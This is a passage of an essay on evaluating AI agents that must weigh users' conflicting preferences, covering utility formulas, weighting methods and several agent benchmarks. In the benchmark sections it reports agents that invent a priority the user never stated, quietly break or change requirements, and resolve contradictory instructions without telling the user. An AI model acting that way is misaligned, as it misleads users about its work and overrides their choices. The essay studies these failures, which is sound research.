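Keeney (1971), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, found a useful formula that needs only a weaker assumption, called utility independence. One feature is *utility independent* of another if the user's choices among gambles on the first do not depend on the level of the second. For example, a user might prefer a certain ten-minute walk to an even chance of five or twenty minutes. If walking time is utility independent of noise, the user must make the same choice whether the hotel is quiet or noisy, although they may care more about the walk in one case than in the other.

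Suppose this holds in both directions. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the user's utilities for each feature taken separately, from 0 to 1, and let *U* be the overall utility, which is 0 if the outcome fails both preferences and 1 if it fully meets both. With the second feature fixed, the user's choices among gambles on the first depend only on *u*₁, so *U* must rise in a straight line with *u*₁. The slope and starting point of that line may vary with *u*₂. The same is true with the roles reversed. The only formulas that are straight lines in each variable have a term for *u*₁, a term for *u*₂, a term for their product and a constant. The constant must be 0, because *U* is 0 when both preferences fail, and the other three coefficients must add up to 1. This gives

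*U* = *k*₁*u*₁ + *k*₂*u*₂ + (1 − *k*₁ − *k*₂)*u*₁*u*₂.

The number *k*₁ is the score of an outcome that fully meets the first preference and completely fails the second, and *k*₂ is the score for the reverse. An evaluator has to learn both from the user, as with any weights.

If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are both 0.3, an outcome that half-meets each preference scores 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.40, which is higher than the 0.30 for an outcome that fully meets one and fails the other. If they are both 0.7, the balanced outcome scores 0.35 + 0.35 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.60, which is lower than the 0.70 for the outcome that meets only one preference.

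| *k*₁ = *k*₂ | Both half met (0.5, 0.5) | One met, one failed (1, 0) | How the preferences relate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | Each is worthless without the other |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Complements |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Independent; a plain average |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.70 | Substitutes |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | Either is enough |

The last row describes the user who needs a station or parking. The first and last rows are limiting cases that Keeney's theorem does not strictly cover, because at some levels of one feature the user no longer cares about the other.

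The formula also distinguishes between the two agents with equal averages. The agent that meets both preferences half the time scores 0.5 in every row, while the agent that always meets exactly one scores 0.3 with the complements and 0.7 with the substitutes.

For ranking single outcomes that are certain, an evaluator could still use a sum. With *k*₁ = *k*₂ = 0.3, the formula is equivalent to

1 + 4.44*U* = (1 + 1.33*u*₁)(1 + 1.33*u*₂),

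and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. In practice, an evaluator could keep the plain average and give a half-met preference about 0.60 instead of 0.50. With *k*₁ = *k*₂ = 0.7, it would get about 0.40. The order of the outcomes would be right in both cases, but averages over tasks could still mislead.

With more preferences, this approach soon becomes impractical. Keeney's general theorem requires the user's utility for every combination of fully met and completely failed preferences. Four preferences have 16 combinations. Two of these fix the ends of the scale, so the user has to judge the other 14. Ten preferences would require 1,022 judgments. In *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*, also from 1971, Keeney treats the sum as a special case of the more general formulas and discusses using those formulas as approximations when their assumptions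 fail. A sum needs only one weight per preference, which probably explains much of its popularity.

### Rules that limit compensation

Evaluators can also directly restrict how far success on one preference makes up for failure on another. One practical reason is that an agent trained on the sum of its preference scores can learn to satisfy the easy preferences and neglect the difficult ones.

The strictest common rule is the *minimum*, which scores an option by its worst-met preference. It assumes that one bad fault spoils everything and that degrees are comparable across preferences, so that 0.5 for quiet is exactly as bad as 0.5 for the gym. Like the strict pass rate, it gives zero to a hotel that lacks only a gym, and it therefore ranks that hotel below one that scores 0.1 on every preference. The minimum makes more sense if each preference belongs to a different person and nobody should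 fare too badly.

The gentler *geometric mean* raises each degree to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. Equal percentage changes count equally, so improving quiet from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as improving it from 0.5 to 1. As long as every degree is above zero, logarithms again turn the product into a sum, so the rule satisfies conjoint independence. But a single zero makes the whole score zero, so hotels A and B get 0 and C wins with 0.5.

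An evaluator might avoid this by giving complete failures a small positive mark, but the winner can depend on the size of that mark. A scores about 0.20 and loses to C if a failure counts as 0.01, but scores about 0.57 and wins if it counts as 0.2. The order flips at roughly 0.14, and few users could say whether having no gym should count as 0.1 or 0.2.

A *veto* sets the score to zero if the degree for some preference falls below a floor, and allows full compensation above it. It suits users with a firm limit, such as someone who can't walk more than a kilometre. For most soft preferences, it makes the score drop too abruptly. With a floor of 0.5 for quiet, hotel C keeps its score of 0.50, while a hotel with 0.49 for quiet and full marks on everything else gets zero. A judge's marks are rarely accurate enough to support that distinction. Several vetoes together can also give every hotel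 in town a score of zero, even though the user still needs a room.

Under *strict priority*, the tiered ordering some solvers use, no gain on a lower preference can make up for even the smallest loss on a higher one. If quiet comes first, a hotel that scores 0.51 for quiet and zero on everything else beats one with 0.50 for quiet and full marks elsewhere.

Treating small differences as ties, an obvious fix, can make the ranking circular. Suppose differences in quiet of less than 0.1 don't count, and the distance to the station breaks ties. Three hotels score 0.50, 0.58 and 0.66 for quiet, and the quieter ones are farther from the station. The first hotel beats the second because they tie on quiet and it is nearer. The second beats the third for the same reason. But the third beats the first because it scores 0.16 higher for quiet, which is enough to count, so no hotel is the best.

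Agents sometimes give one preference strict priority without being asked to. When an agent in the marketplace benchmark *CAVEAT* bought whatever was best on the first-named preference, it claimed in its written reasoning that the user wanted to prioritise that preference. Li and colleagues call this *objective drift*.

### Scoring against the best available outcome

A low score can mean that the agent chose badly or that nothing better existed. To tell which, an evaluator can compare the outcome with the best one available. Suppose the town also has a hotel D, which is quiet, serves breakfast and has a gym, but is far from the station. Its degrees are (1, 0, 1, 1), and its weighted sum is 0.45 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.75. If no other hotel scores higher, the agent that booked A achieved 0.65/0.75, or 87% of the best possible score. The figure is 73% for B and 67% for C.

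A has the best percentage, but it is the only one of the three that D dominates. D matches A on quiet, station and breakfast and also has a gym, so booking A was a mistake under any positive weights, even though the user missed out only on the gym. B is nearer the station than D, so it would be the right choice for someone who cares enough about that. C is also nearer the station than D, but no set of weights makes it the best, because it can beat D only if the station has more than half the weight, and B only if quiet does. The minimum still ranks C first. Dominance can therefore show that an agent made a mistake without relying on exact weights, but it can't show how serious the mistake was.

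The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. Suppose the user adds a wish for wifi, which every hotel offers, with a weight of 0.5, and the evaluator halves the other weights. A now scores 0.825 and D scores 0.875, so A gets 94% of the best possible score, although the choice between them is the same as before. To avoid this, an evaluator can measure how far the outcome moves from a baseline towards the best option. If the baseline is C, the worst of the four hotels, A achieves 60% of the possible improvement with or without wifi. But the result then depends on the baseline, and using a much worse hotel would raise the percentage for any of the four except the best.

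*CAVEAT* takes its baseline from the user's request. Besides counting how often agents buy the best product, Li and colleagues calculate a graded score. For each preference *k*, they compare the purchased product's value *xₖ* with the level that the user requires, *Rₖ*, and with the best value among products that meet every hard requirement, *Bₖ*:

*sₖ* = clip((*xₖ* − *Rₖ*)/(*Bₖ* − *Rₖ*))

Suppose a user wants the cheapest laptop under $1,000 and the longest battery life, with a minimum of 10 hours. Among suitable laptops, the lowest price is $700 and the longest battery life is 20 hours. An $850 laptop that lasts 18 hours gets 0.5 for price, because it achieves half of the possible saving, and 0.8 for battery life, because it achieves 8 of the 10 possible extra hours. The final score is the average of the squares, (0.25 + 0.64)/2, or about 0.45. The score is zero if the purchase breaks a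 hard requirement or the agent buys nothing.

Li and colleagues square the marks to be strict about partial success, but squaring also favours lopsided outcomes. A laptop that is best on one preference and only just meets the requirement on the other scores 0.50, while one that gets 70% of the way on both scores 0.49. The minimum and the geometric mean favour balanced outcomes instead. Squaring doesn't change the best product's score, because in *CAVEAT* that product gets full marks on everything. But using the graded score to compare the other products assumes a rate of exchange between preferences, with equal weights. Simply counting best purchases avoids that assumption.

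Across five models, adding sponsored listings and other sales tactics cut the share of runs in which the agent bought the best product from 78.6% to 17.3%, and the average graded score from 0.835 to 0.263. Runs that missed the best product averaged about 0.11 with the tactics and 0.23 without them. Li and colleagues conclude that the tactics push agents toward products that serve users poorly, not just toward close runners-up. That seems right, although squaring makes the gap look larger. A product that gets a third of the way from the requirement to the best value on every preference also scores 0.11, and the average includes zeros for broken requirements.

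### Acceptable is easier than best

*COMPASS*, the benchmark of trips to national parks, finds the best available trip for each of its 281 tasks by scoring every combination of hotel, flight and permit that meets the hard constraints. In 154 tasks, the user wants the best value on one measure, such as the lowest price. In the other 127, the user has a list of wishes and wants as many met as possible.

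Some of these lists are impossible to satisfy in full. One user wants a business retreat at Grand Teton with eight features, including a gym, a spa and an airport shuttle. Of the 103 packages that meet the hard constraints, the best has six of the eight. For a trip to Arches, the best of 19,589 packages has five of seven features. An agent that finds these packages has done as well as possible, but its average satisfaction would be only 0.75 and 0.71, and both trips would count as failures under a strict pass rate.

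The proprietary models that Qin and colleagues tested, from 2025 and early 2026, met every hard constraint on 70–90% of tasks but found a trip in the top few percent on only about 20–60%. The users had explicitly asked for the cheapest trip or the one with the most features, so an acceptable trip wasn't enough.

An agent's success rate depends considerably on the cut-off for the top group. In five repeated runs, Claude Sonnet 4 found a trip in the top 5% on 34% of tasks, in the top 10% on 40%, and in the top 20% on 53%. The size of the top group also depends on the task. The top 5% is about five packages at Grand Teton and almost a thousand at Arches. A list of seven wishes allows only eight possible counts of satisfied wishes, so thousands of the Arches packages must tie.

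Choosing a trip that scores below the best isn't always a clear mistake. If the user cares only about price, a more expensive trip is worse. But if the user has a wish list, a trip with four of the features might include one that the best-scoring trip, with five, lacks, and a user who cared especially about that feature might prefer it. *COMPASS* counts all wishes equally, so some of the measured shortfall could reflect this equal weighting more than the agents' choices.

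Much of the gap comes from too little searching. Leading models made errors in fewer than 2% of their tool calls, so Qin and colleagues looked at how much information each model collected. Models that found more hotels and flights generally found better trips. In one example, a user who could travel any time in August wanted the cheapest trip from New York to Yellowstone. GPT-5 checked weekday departures across the month, while Claude Sonnet 4 tried two dates without explaining why it chose them, then booked hotel nights that didn't match the flights. Letting models write programs to search the database helped, raising the share of tasks on which Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the top 10% from 57% to 66%.

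Li and colleagues found the same weakness in a harsher setting. On their five hardest tasks, with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 90% of runs without sales tactics and in none of the 50 runs with them. In all 50, it stopped on the first page and bought something that met the hard requirements. Its score against the best product in the shop was therefore very low, but that score doesn't show how sensibly it compared the products it had seen. An evaluator can test this by also scoring the purchase against the best product the agent inspected. An agent that does badly only on the first score needs to search more, while one that does badly on both also needs to compare products more carefully.

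Agents, as well as evaluators, can use dominance. Li and colleagues told the agent to discard a product only if it broke a hard requirement or another suitable product dominated it. Instructions of this kind raised the share of best purchases on the hardest tasks from 0% to 13.3%. The share rose to 80% when the agent also had to write down the user's request before browsing and could use a tool to check whether it had searched widely enough. It was 66.7% with the tool alone and 6.7% with the written request alone, so most of the improvement came from better searching and checking.

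On a live booking site, nobody can list every available trip, so the best one is unknown. Qin and colleagues suggest that evaluators may then have to rank agents against each other. An evaluator could also divide each agent's score by the best that any agent achieved, but adding an agent that beat the previous best would lower every other agent's percentage.

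## Where do the weights come from?

So far, the weights in the hotel example, from 0.45 for quiet down to 0.10 for the gym, have had no source. An evaluator who scores bookings for real users can ask those users for weights, infer them from people's choices, have a language model estimate them, or weight every preference equally.

### Asking the user

The quickest method is to have the user rate each preference from 1 to 10 and divide each rating by the total. But many users will call everything fairly important. If someone rates quiet 9, the station 7, breakfast 6 and the gym 5, the weights come out at 0.33, 0.26, 0.22 and 0.19. The order of importance is the same as before, but hotel B now beats hotel A, 0.67 to 0.56.

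Ratings also ignore how much the available options vary. Suppose the user would pay up to $40 a night more for a quiet room than for a noisy one. If hotels in one town cost between $120 and $160, going from the most expensive to the cheapest is worth as much to the user as going from noisy to quiet, so price and quiet should have equal weights. If prices in a second town run from $120 to $280, going from the most expensive to the cheapest is worth four times as much as quiet, so the weights should be 0.8 for price and 0.2 for quiet, even though the user's tastes are the same. An evaluator who kept equal weights in the second town would score hotels as if the user would pay $160 extra for quiet.

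A weight is the value of moving an attribute from the level that scores 0 to the level that scores 1, so it means nothing without that range. Pass/fail criteria have ranges too, though they are easier to overlook. "Near the station" deserves a small weight if the hotels that fail it are a 15-minute walk away, and a large one if they are in the next town.

In *swing weighting*, the user compares improvements across each feature's full range, from worst to best. The evaluator describes a hotel that is as bad as possible on every feature: noisy, 40 minutes from the station, with no breakfast and no gym. The user gives 100 points to the improvement they want most, then rates the others against it. If quiet gets 100, the station 56, breakfast 44 and the gym 22, dividing by the total of 222 gives the weights in the hotel example. This is harder for the user, who has to imagine hotels that may not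 exist, and the evaluator has to adjust the weights whenever the range changes.

### Inferring weights from choices

Many people find it easier to choose between two products than to put numbers on their preferences. In *conjoint analysis*, a market-research method from the 1970s, researchers show people products that differ in several features at once, then infer from their choices how much they value each feature.

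Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Your Reviews Replicate You*, used it on computer monitors with five features, each at two levels. Each of 16 questions paired a monitor with its opposite on every feature. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature affected the choices. Each feature's importance is its estimate divided by the sum of all five. Panel type had an importance of 33% (estimate 0.774), resolution 29% (0.688), screen size 21% (0.484), refresh rate 16% (0.376) and screen shape 1% (0.033).

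These percentages also depend on the range of options compared. The two resolutions were 4K and 8K, and respondents preferred 4K, the lower one. If the choice had been between 4K and ordinary HD, the importance of resolution could have been very different.

The respondents were 200 simulated customers, each a language model with access to one Reddit user's posts. Xuan and colleagues checked them by having the model predict 163 comparisons that users had made in their posts, given each user's earlier posts. They report 87.73% accuracy, although their count of 149 correct answers implies 91%. But each comparison was between two versions of one feature, such as 1440p and 4K, so the result shows only that the model can predict which version a user likes, not how much of one feature the user would give up for another, which is what a weight measures. The researchers didn't ask the real users the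 16 questions.

Weights can be based on choices made by people other than the users. For *TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), 203 travel experts compared 1,468 pairs of workable itineraries, with three experts judging each pair. A program then searched for the 13 weights that best reproduced the majority's choices. On pairs held back from the search, the resulting score agreed with the experts 60.29% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Experts agreed with each other 71.69% of the time, even though they could also reject both plans. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which compared whole plans without using weights, agreed with the experts 60.09% of the time.

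The exact weights hardly affected this result. Several variations gave between 58.5% and 61.3%, and a different statistical method applied to the same 13 features gave 58.2%. Part of this stability was guaranteed, because in one test Qu and colleagues multiplied the weights for general quality and for user preferences by the same factor, which can't change how two workable plans rank. The low agreement under every set of weights suggests that the experts cared about things the 13 features didn't capture, which reweighting can't fix.

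The fitted weights also show whose preferences the score represents. In one set of requests, real users had given only a destination and a trip length, and the researchers added preferences from a fixed list, such as a relaxed pace. The best fit gave general quality a weight of 1.0 and these preferences 0.1. A plan that ignored all of the preferences could lose at most 0.1, which a small improvement in general quality would offset. For requests that users had written in their own words, the weight for following the request was 1.4. An evaluator who used the first set of weights would mostly measure what experts consider a good trip and would barely measure whether the agent did what the user asked.

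### The case for equal weights

If exact weights matter so little, an evaluator might not bother with them. The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the classic case for this in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). Dawes compared experts' predictions, such as how well graduate students would do, with simple sums of the same information. Sums with equal weights generally beat the experts, and often did about as well as sums with weights fitted to limited data. Dawes argued that people are good at picking the relevant factors and knowing whether more or less of each is better, but bad at combining them. Fitted weights also reflect chance patterns in the sample.

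Equal weights still require a common scale, so they don't avoid the problem of ranges. They also work much better when the attributes go together. Suppose quiet and nearness to the station vary equally across hotels and have a correlation of *r*, and a user cares three times as much about quiet. The correlation between the user's weighted score and an equally weighted one is then

√((1 + *r*)/2) / √(0.625 + 0.375*r*).

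If quiet hotels tend to be near the station (*r* = 0.5), the two scores correlate at 0.96, and the weights hardly matter. The correlation between the scores falls to 0.89 if quietness and closeness are uncorrelated (*r* = 0), and to 0.55 if quiet hotels tend to be far away (*r* = −0.8).

Conflicting preferences produce this last case. If quiet and distance from the station are the only concerns, and an evaluator removes every dominated hotel, each quieter hotel that remains must be farther from the station. Equal weights are therefore least reliable when the user faces a trade-off. Dawes's evidence also concerned predictions, which researchers could check against what happened. A score meant to represent a user's preferences needs weights that match how much the user cares about each one.

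Evidence from checklists gives some support to both sides. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used six benchmarks in which one of two answers is marked as better, and measured how often each weighting scheme scored that answer higher. Equal weights did so between 58.3% and 80.5% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Having a language model assign the weights directly changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on every benchmark.

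A more elaborate method did better, by 1.3 to 4.2 points. The model picked the more important criterion from every pair, and the researchers turned these choices into ratios. Suppose it ranks quiet above the station and the gym, and the station above the gym, and each choice counts as a ratio of 2 to 1. Quiet's ratios are then 1 to itself, 2 to the station and 2 to the gym. With three criteria, each weight is proportional to the cube root of the product of its ratios, which gives 0.49 for quiet, 0.31 for the station and 0.20 for the gym. With a ratio of 3 to 1, the weights would be 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14. The comparisons determine only the order of the criteria, so the evaluator has to choose the ratio. Yang and colleagues chose it separately for each benchmark, which may have raised the method's scores slightly, although every ratio they tried from 2 upwards beat the best rival method on average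 across four benchmarks.

### Working out importance from a conversation

Users often reveal what matters to them while explaining what they want. *AWARE-US* (Kurmaz, 2026) tests whether an agent can pick this up. Simulated users look for a car, but no car in the database meets all their requirements, so the agent has to drop one requirement. One user wants a large Chevrolet pickup that costs at most $24,515, gets at least 20 miles per gallon on the highway and runs on flex-fuel. The user calls the price a must-have (hidden weight 0.38), strongly prefers a large truck (0.33), describes the mileage as a "nice floor" (0.17) and is flexible about the fuel (0.12). The agent should drop the flex-fuel requirement because it has the lowest weight.

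The benchmark compares three ways of inferring how important each wish is to the user. In local weighting, the model assigns a weight to each wish as soon as the user answers a question about it. In global weighting, it assigns all the weights together after the conversation. In pairwise ranking, it compares the wishes two at a time to rank them. *Relax match* is the share of cases in which the agent drops the wish with the lowest hidden weight. *Car match* is the share in which it drops that wish and also recommends the car that scores best under the hidden weights.

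| Method | Relax match, untrained | Car match, untrained | Relax match, trained | Car match, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local weighting | 55% | 47.5% | 52% | 48% |
| Global weighting | 40% | 25% | 56% | 36% |
| Pairwise ranking | 12.5% | 10% | not tested | not tested |

All these results are for a small model, Qwen3-8B. The untrained results come from 40 cases with four wishes each, where dropping any one wish would have produced a match. The trained results come from a mixed set of 25 cases, some with only two wishes, so comparing the two halves of the table doesn't show the effect of training. On those 25 cases, the model dropped the right wish 14 times with global weighting and 13 times with local weighting, which is no real difference. It found the right car 9 times with global weighting and 12 times with local weighting, also a small gap.

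Pairwise ranking did worse than chance, since dropping one of four wishes at random would be right 25% of the time. One reason is that in 30% of its cases the agent failed to record the wishes correctly, found a car that seemed to fit and dropped nothing. The result therefore doesn't show that comparing wishes in pairs is a bad idea, especially since a similar approach worked best for Yang and colleagues.

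The test was also easier than real conversations in one respect. GPT-5 wrote the users' descriptions from the hidden weights, using set phrases for different levels of importance. A real user might mention a fuel type without saying how much it matters. Larger models would probably do better than Qwen3-8B, but they can't recover a priority that the user never expressed.

### Do a model's judgments fit together?

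Using a model to estimate weights assumes that its answers describe one stable set of preferences. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models written descriptions of people's preferences, then asked the most each person would pay for an item and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another.

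A model's estimates of a person's preferences should be consistent with each other. Suppose a model estimates that someone would pay up to $200 for a quiet room and $150 for a noisy one, and both cost $120. The quiet room's price should then have to rise by $50 before the person stops preferring it. If the model instead estimates $90, no set of values for the two rooms can reproduce all three estimates.

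The researchers asked about flights, apartments and hotels, repeated each question 15 times and averaged the answers. They then looked for the values that came closest to reproducing all the averages. For flights and apartments, the remaining error was typically 1.6% to 6.1% of the price, depending on the model. For hotels it was 18.9% to 44.9%, or about $104 to $247, but the hotel questions were structured differently, so the comparison is rough. Answers to the two kinds of question differed clearly in 42% to 88% of comparisons, and they favoured opposite offers in one to six of the 48 comparisons per model.

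More repetitions wouldn't solve this, because the averages themselves are inconsistent with each other. A better formula wouldn't solve it either, because the fit allowed each item to have any value, and neither a weighted sum nor a formula in which preferences interact could do better than that. Some of the error may come from assuming that a dollar is worth the same to a person at every price, which is false for someone with a strict budget.

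An evaluator who derives weights from a model's answers may therefore get different weights by wording the question differently. Scoring the agents with the weights from each kind of question would at least show whether the same agent comes out ahead. Ford and colleagues recommend checking a model's judgments against real people's where possible. They used no human data themselves, and people are also inconsistent about what they would pay, so it's unclear whether the models are any worse. Their test covers only judgments in dollars, so the importance scores in *AWARE-US* might be more consistent, but an evaluator shouldn't assume so.

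### When the weights reward the wrong answer

A checklist of sensible criteria can still favour the worse answer if several minor criteria together outweigh an essential one. Yang and colleagues give an example in which the user asks for the capital of France. If all the criteria have equal weight, a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing scores higher than the correct answer, Paris.

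Overlapping criteria have a similar effect because they reward the same quality several times. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, describe an essay checklist that gives five points each for clear writing, clarity of prose and writing that is easy to understand. They suggest treating a criterion as redundant if removing it would change only how the checklist distributes points, not what it evaluates. Another remedy is to lower the weights of criteria whose marks tend to rise and fall together. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a method of this kind beat equal weights on all six benchmarks, by 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points.

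An answer can also fail at the main task and keep most of its score. Aich and colleagues measure this with *failure score retention*, the largest share of the score that an answer can keep after failing one core criterion and meeting all the others. If all weights are positive, it is

1 − (smallest weight of a core criterion / sum of all weights).

Their example is a memo on whether to freeze a project called Palisade for external review. A bad checklist gives five points each for the correct filename, a certain error figure and clear headings, but only one point for the right recommendation. A memo with the wrong recommendation can still score 15 of 16 points, or 94%. A better checklist gives five points for the recommendation, three for the error figure and one for the filename, so the same memo can score at most 4 of 9 points, or 44%. In the hotel example, if quiet is the only core criterion,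 a hotel that fails it can score at most 55%, which is what the noisy hotel B scores.

Across 60 checklists written by human experts for professional and programming tasks, failure score retention averaged 95%. This high average partly reflects the length of the lists. A checklist with 20 equally weighted criteria, at least one of them core, has a retention of 95% even if its weights are reasonable.

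Comparing the weights with the importance of the criteria is more informative. Aich and colleagues had GPT-5.5 play five experts for each task and vote on which criteria were essential. The correlation between votes and weights was negative in 10 of the 48 checklists where they could calculate it, so criteria with more votes tended to have lower weights. Because the panel was simulated, this shows a disagreement between the people who wrote the checklists and a language model, and the people may sometimes have been right. Reading the criteria won't reveal a mismatch between weight and importance. When the researchers moved points from core criteria to others without changing any wording, 16 of their 17 other measures of checklist quality didn't change.

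With five core criteria, better weights can't reduce failure score retention below 80%, and reaching 80% requires giving each of the five a fifth of the points and everything else nothing. If failing any one of them should mean failing overall, the evaluator has to use a veto or make them hard constraints.

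## What should a score say when preferences conflict?

Users rarely give exact weights, so an evaluator often has to score an outcome without knowing which preference should take priority. The score should report different things depending on where the conflict comes from. Sometimes no available outcome meets every preference, as when all the quiet hotels in town are far from the station. Sometimes the instructions contradict each other, as when a user asks for one room in the first line and two in the last, and no hotel could satisfy both. Sometimes the evaluator has to compare two outcomes that are each better on a different preference, like hotels A and B.

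An agent learns by searching that nothing suitable is available, but it can find a contradiction by reading the request carefully, though this isn't always easy. *VCIFBench* (2026), a benchmark of instructions about videos, includes sets of three constraints that conflict only when all three apply. The same could happen in a travel request to arrive on Friday, leave on Sunday and stay three nights. Any two of these are compatible, so an agent that checks only pairs will miss the contradiction.

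### When nothing on offer fits

If the user has stated a priority, the agent can give up the least important wish, and the evaluator can check whether it dropped the right one, as Kurmaz does with car buyers. Other users have a fallback. For example, someone who wants a hotel near the station might accept one on a direct tram line. When no option can meet a preference, *ACCORD* scores the agent on the user's fallback instead. Scoring the original wish would give every agent zero, whether or not it found the hotel on the tram line.

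For each such preference, *ACCORD* adds a decoy travel option to keep agents from succeeding by luck. The decoy meets all the user's other preferences but not the fallback, so only an agent that learns about the fallback can reliably tell the decoy from the right choice.

*HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents find out what users would accept when their first request can't be met. Simulated users looked for help with needs such as food or utility bills among 3,971 social services in Indiana. In half of the 240 conversations, no service met the user's first request, and the user revealed an acceptable alternative only if the agent asked about relaxing that request. Averaged over seven models, agents chose exactly the right services in 74% of the conversations where the first request could be met and 43% of the rest. GPT-5.4 had the smallest drop, from 72.5% to 55.8%,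 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had the largest, from 85.0% to 38.3%.

This kind of test rewards asking without giving points for the question itself. The drawback is that a wrong final choice can have several causes, and an evaluator has to read the search log to tell them apart. In *HoosierHelp*, some agents gave up when a search returned nothing, some relaxed too many requirements at once, and some forgot what the user had told them earlier.

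Another approach is to assess what the agent tells the user. Two agents could book the same hotel on the tram line and get the same outcome score, even though only one told the user about the tram. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use apps for people, requires an agent that can't complete part of a task to say so, and then either ask for a revised goal or propose alternatives. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label how 18 models handled such situations in everyday tasks. Most GPT and Claude models explained the conflict and offered a workable alternative, though some smaller ones did so less often. Qwen models, and especially Google's models, more often broke or changed a requirement without making this clear.

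### When the instructions contradict each other

An ordinary checklist handles contradictory instructions badly. If two of ten criteria contradict each other, no agent can score above 0.9 on a plain average, and every agent has a strict pass rate of zero. An agent that stops to ask which instruction the user meant has produced nothing yet, so it may score zero on all ten and rank below an agent that silently picked one.

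In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) scored the reply itself. They started with 100 writing requests and added instructions that contradicted existing ones. One email request, for example, called for exactly five sentences and also for at least ten. They sorted the replies into four types: the model ignored the conflict and wrote the text, pointed out the conflict and asked for clarification, pointed it out and resolved it on its own, or refused for some other reason. They consider asking for clarification the best response because it leaves the decision with the user.

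The models were good at finding contradictions when asked to look for them. On a mix of requests with and without a contradiction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3% on F1, which penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms. But when asked only to write the text, it mentioned the conflict in just 45% of cases, asking for clarification in 36% and resolving it openly in 9%. That was the best result of the six models tested. GPT-4o, an older model, wrote the text without comment 97.5% of the time when a request had one or two contradictions.

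*Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum et al., 2026) found a similar gap in five small and mid-sized models given two opposing roles, such as representing both the buyer and the seller. The models raised the conflict in 96% of replies when asked whether the roles were compatible, but didn't mention it in half of their replies on ordinary tasks. Asking directly hints at the answer, so the 96% probably overstates how often a model would identify the conflict unprompted.

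Even an apparent compromise can favour one side. When a judge placed the replies on a scale between the two roles, 35% of those it had labelled as compromises were off the midpoint. When the roles were buyer and seller, 62% of the compromises leaned toward the buyer. An evaluator who gives credit for "balancing both instructions" would miss this bias.

If the agent doesn't mention the conflict, its choice may depend on something as arbitrary as the order of the instructions. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as different ways of capitalising the same name. When two conflicting instructions were in one message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either chose the first, depending on the model. An earlier study by He et al. found the opposite, with models more likely to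 follow later constraints. The two studies used different models and different kinds of instructions, so it's hard to tell which difference explains the opposite results. Evaluators should at least test each contradiction in both orders.

Using a keyword search, Laddha and colleagues found that at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions also flagged the conflict or hedged. The figure excludes replies that only asked a question, because they followed neither instruction.

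Telling models to ask for clarification can also make them ask when nothing conflicts. When He and colleagues added a prompt to check for conflicts and request clarification, GPT-4o asked for it on 96% of the requests with one contradiction, up from 1%, but also on 40% of the requests with none. If one request in ten contained a contradiction, the model would ask about roughly 46 of every 100 requests, and 36 of those questions would be unnecessary. This agent would get nearly full marks on a benchmark that contains only contradictory requests, so an evaluator also needs requests without contradictions, on which asking lowers the score.

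The score should depend on how much harm a wrong guess would do. If a user asks for a five-sentence email but also mentions ten sentences, writing five and pointing out the conflict is probably more helpful than asking first. The agent should ask before making a non-refundable booking.

### Does the checklist settle the comparison?

Once the agents have finished, the evaluator may have two outcomes that are each better on something, and no exact weights. There is a simple test of whether the checklist still determines a winner. Let *dⱼ* be the first outcome's mark on preference *j* minus the second's. For weights *wⱼ* that sum to 1, the difference between the two scores is

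*D*(*w*) = Σⱼ *wⱼdⱼ*.

The evaluator then finds the smallest and largest values of *D* across all *admissible* weightings, meaning every set of weights consistent with what the user has said. If both values are positive, the first outcome wins under every admissible weighting, and if both are negative, the second does. Otherwise, the checklist doesn't settle the comparison.

Hotel A is quiet and serves breakfast, while hotel B is near the station and has breakfast and a gym. The differences are 1 for quiet, −1 for the station, 0 for breakfast and −1 for the gym, so

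*D* = *w*(quiet) − *w*(station) − *w*(gym).

A beats B only if the weight on quiet is greater than the weights on the station and the gym combined. With the weights used so far, it is, by 0.45 to 0.35. If the user hasn't said how important each preference is, *D* can be anything from −1 to 1.

Suppose the user only ranks the wishes by importance: quiet, station, breakfast, gym. *D* is linear in the weights, so the evaluator can find its highest and lowest values by checking only the corners of the set of weights that fit this order. The four corners put all the weight on quiet, or split it equally among the first two, the first three or all four wishes. *D* is 1, 0, 0 and −0.25 at these corners, respectively. Because *D* can be positive or negative, the order alone can't decide between A and B.

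The order does decide between A and hotel C, which half-meets every wish. Here the difference is

*D* = ½[*w*(quiet) − *w*(station)] + ½[*w*(breakfast) − *w*(gym)].

Neither bracket can be negative under the user's order of preferences, so A wins unless quiet and the station have equal weight and breakfast and the gym also have equal weight. That order doesn't determine whether B or C ranks higher, because B beats C only if quiet has less than half the total weight.

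This idea comes from a method called *robust ordinal regression*. *Ordinal regression revisited* (Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński, 2008) starts with a person's choices between a few reference options and considers all the additive scoring functions that would reproduce those choices. One option is *necessarily* preferred to another if it scores at least as high under all of these functions, and *possibly* preferred if it scores at least as high under at least one.

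Their method lets both the weights and the degrees of satisfaction vary, which makes it harder to reach a verdict. For example, if C's marks could be as high as 0.7, the user's order would no longer settle the comparison between A and C, because C would win with those marks under the original weights.

### Judges that pick a winner anyway

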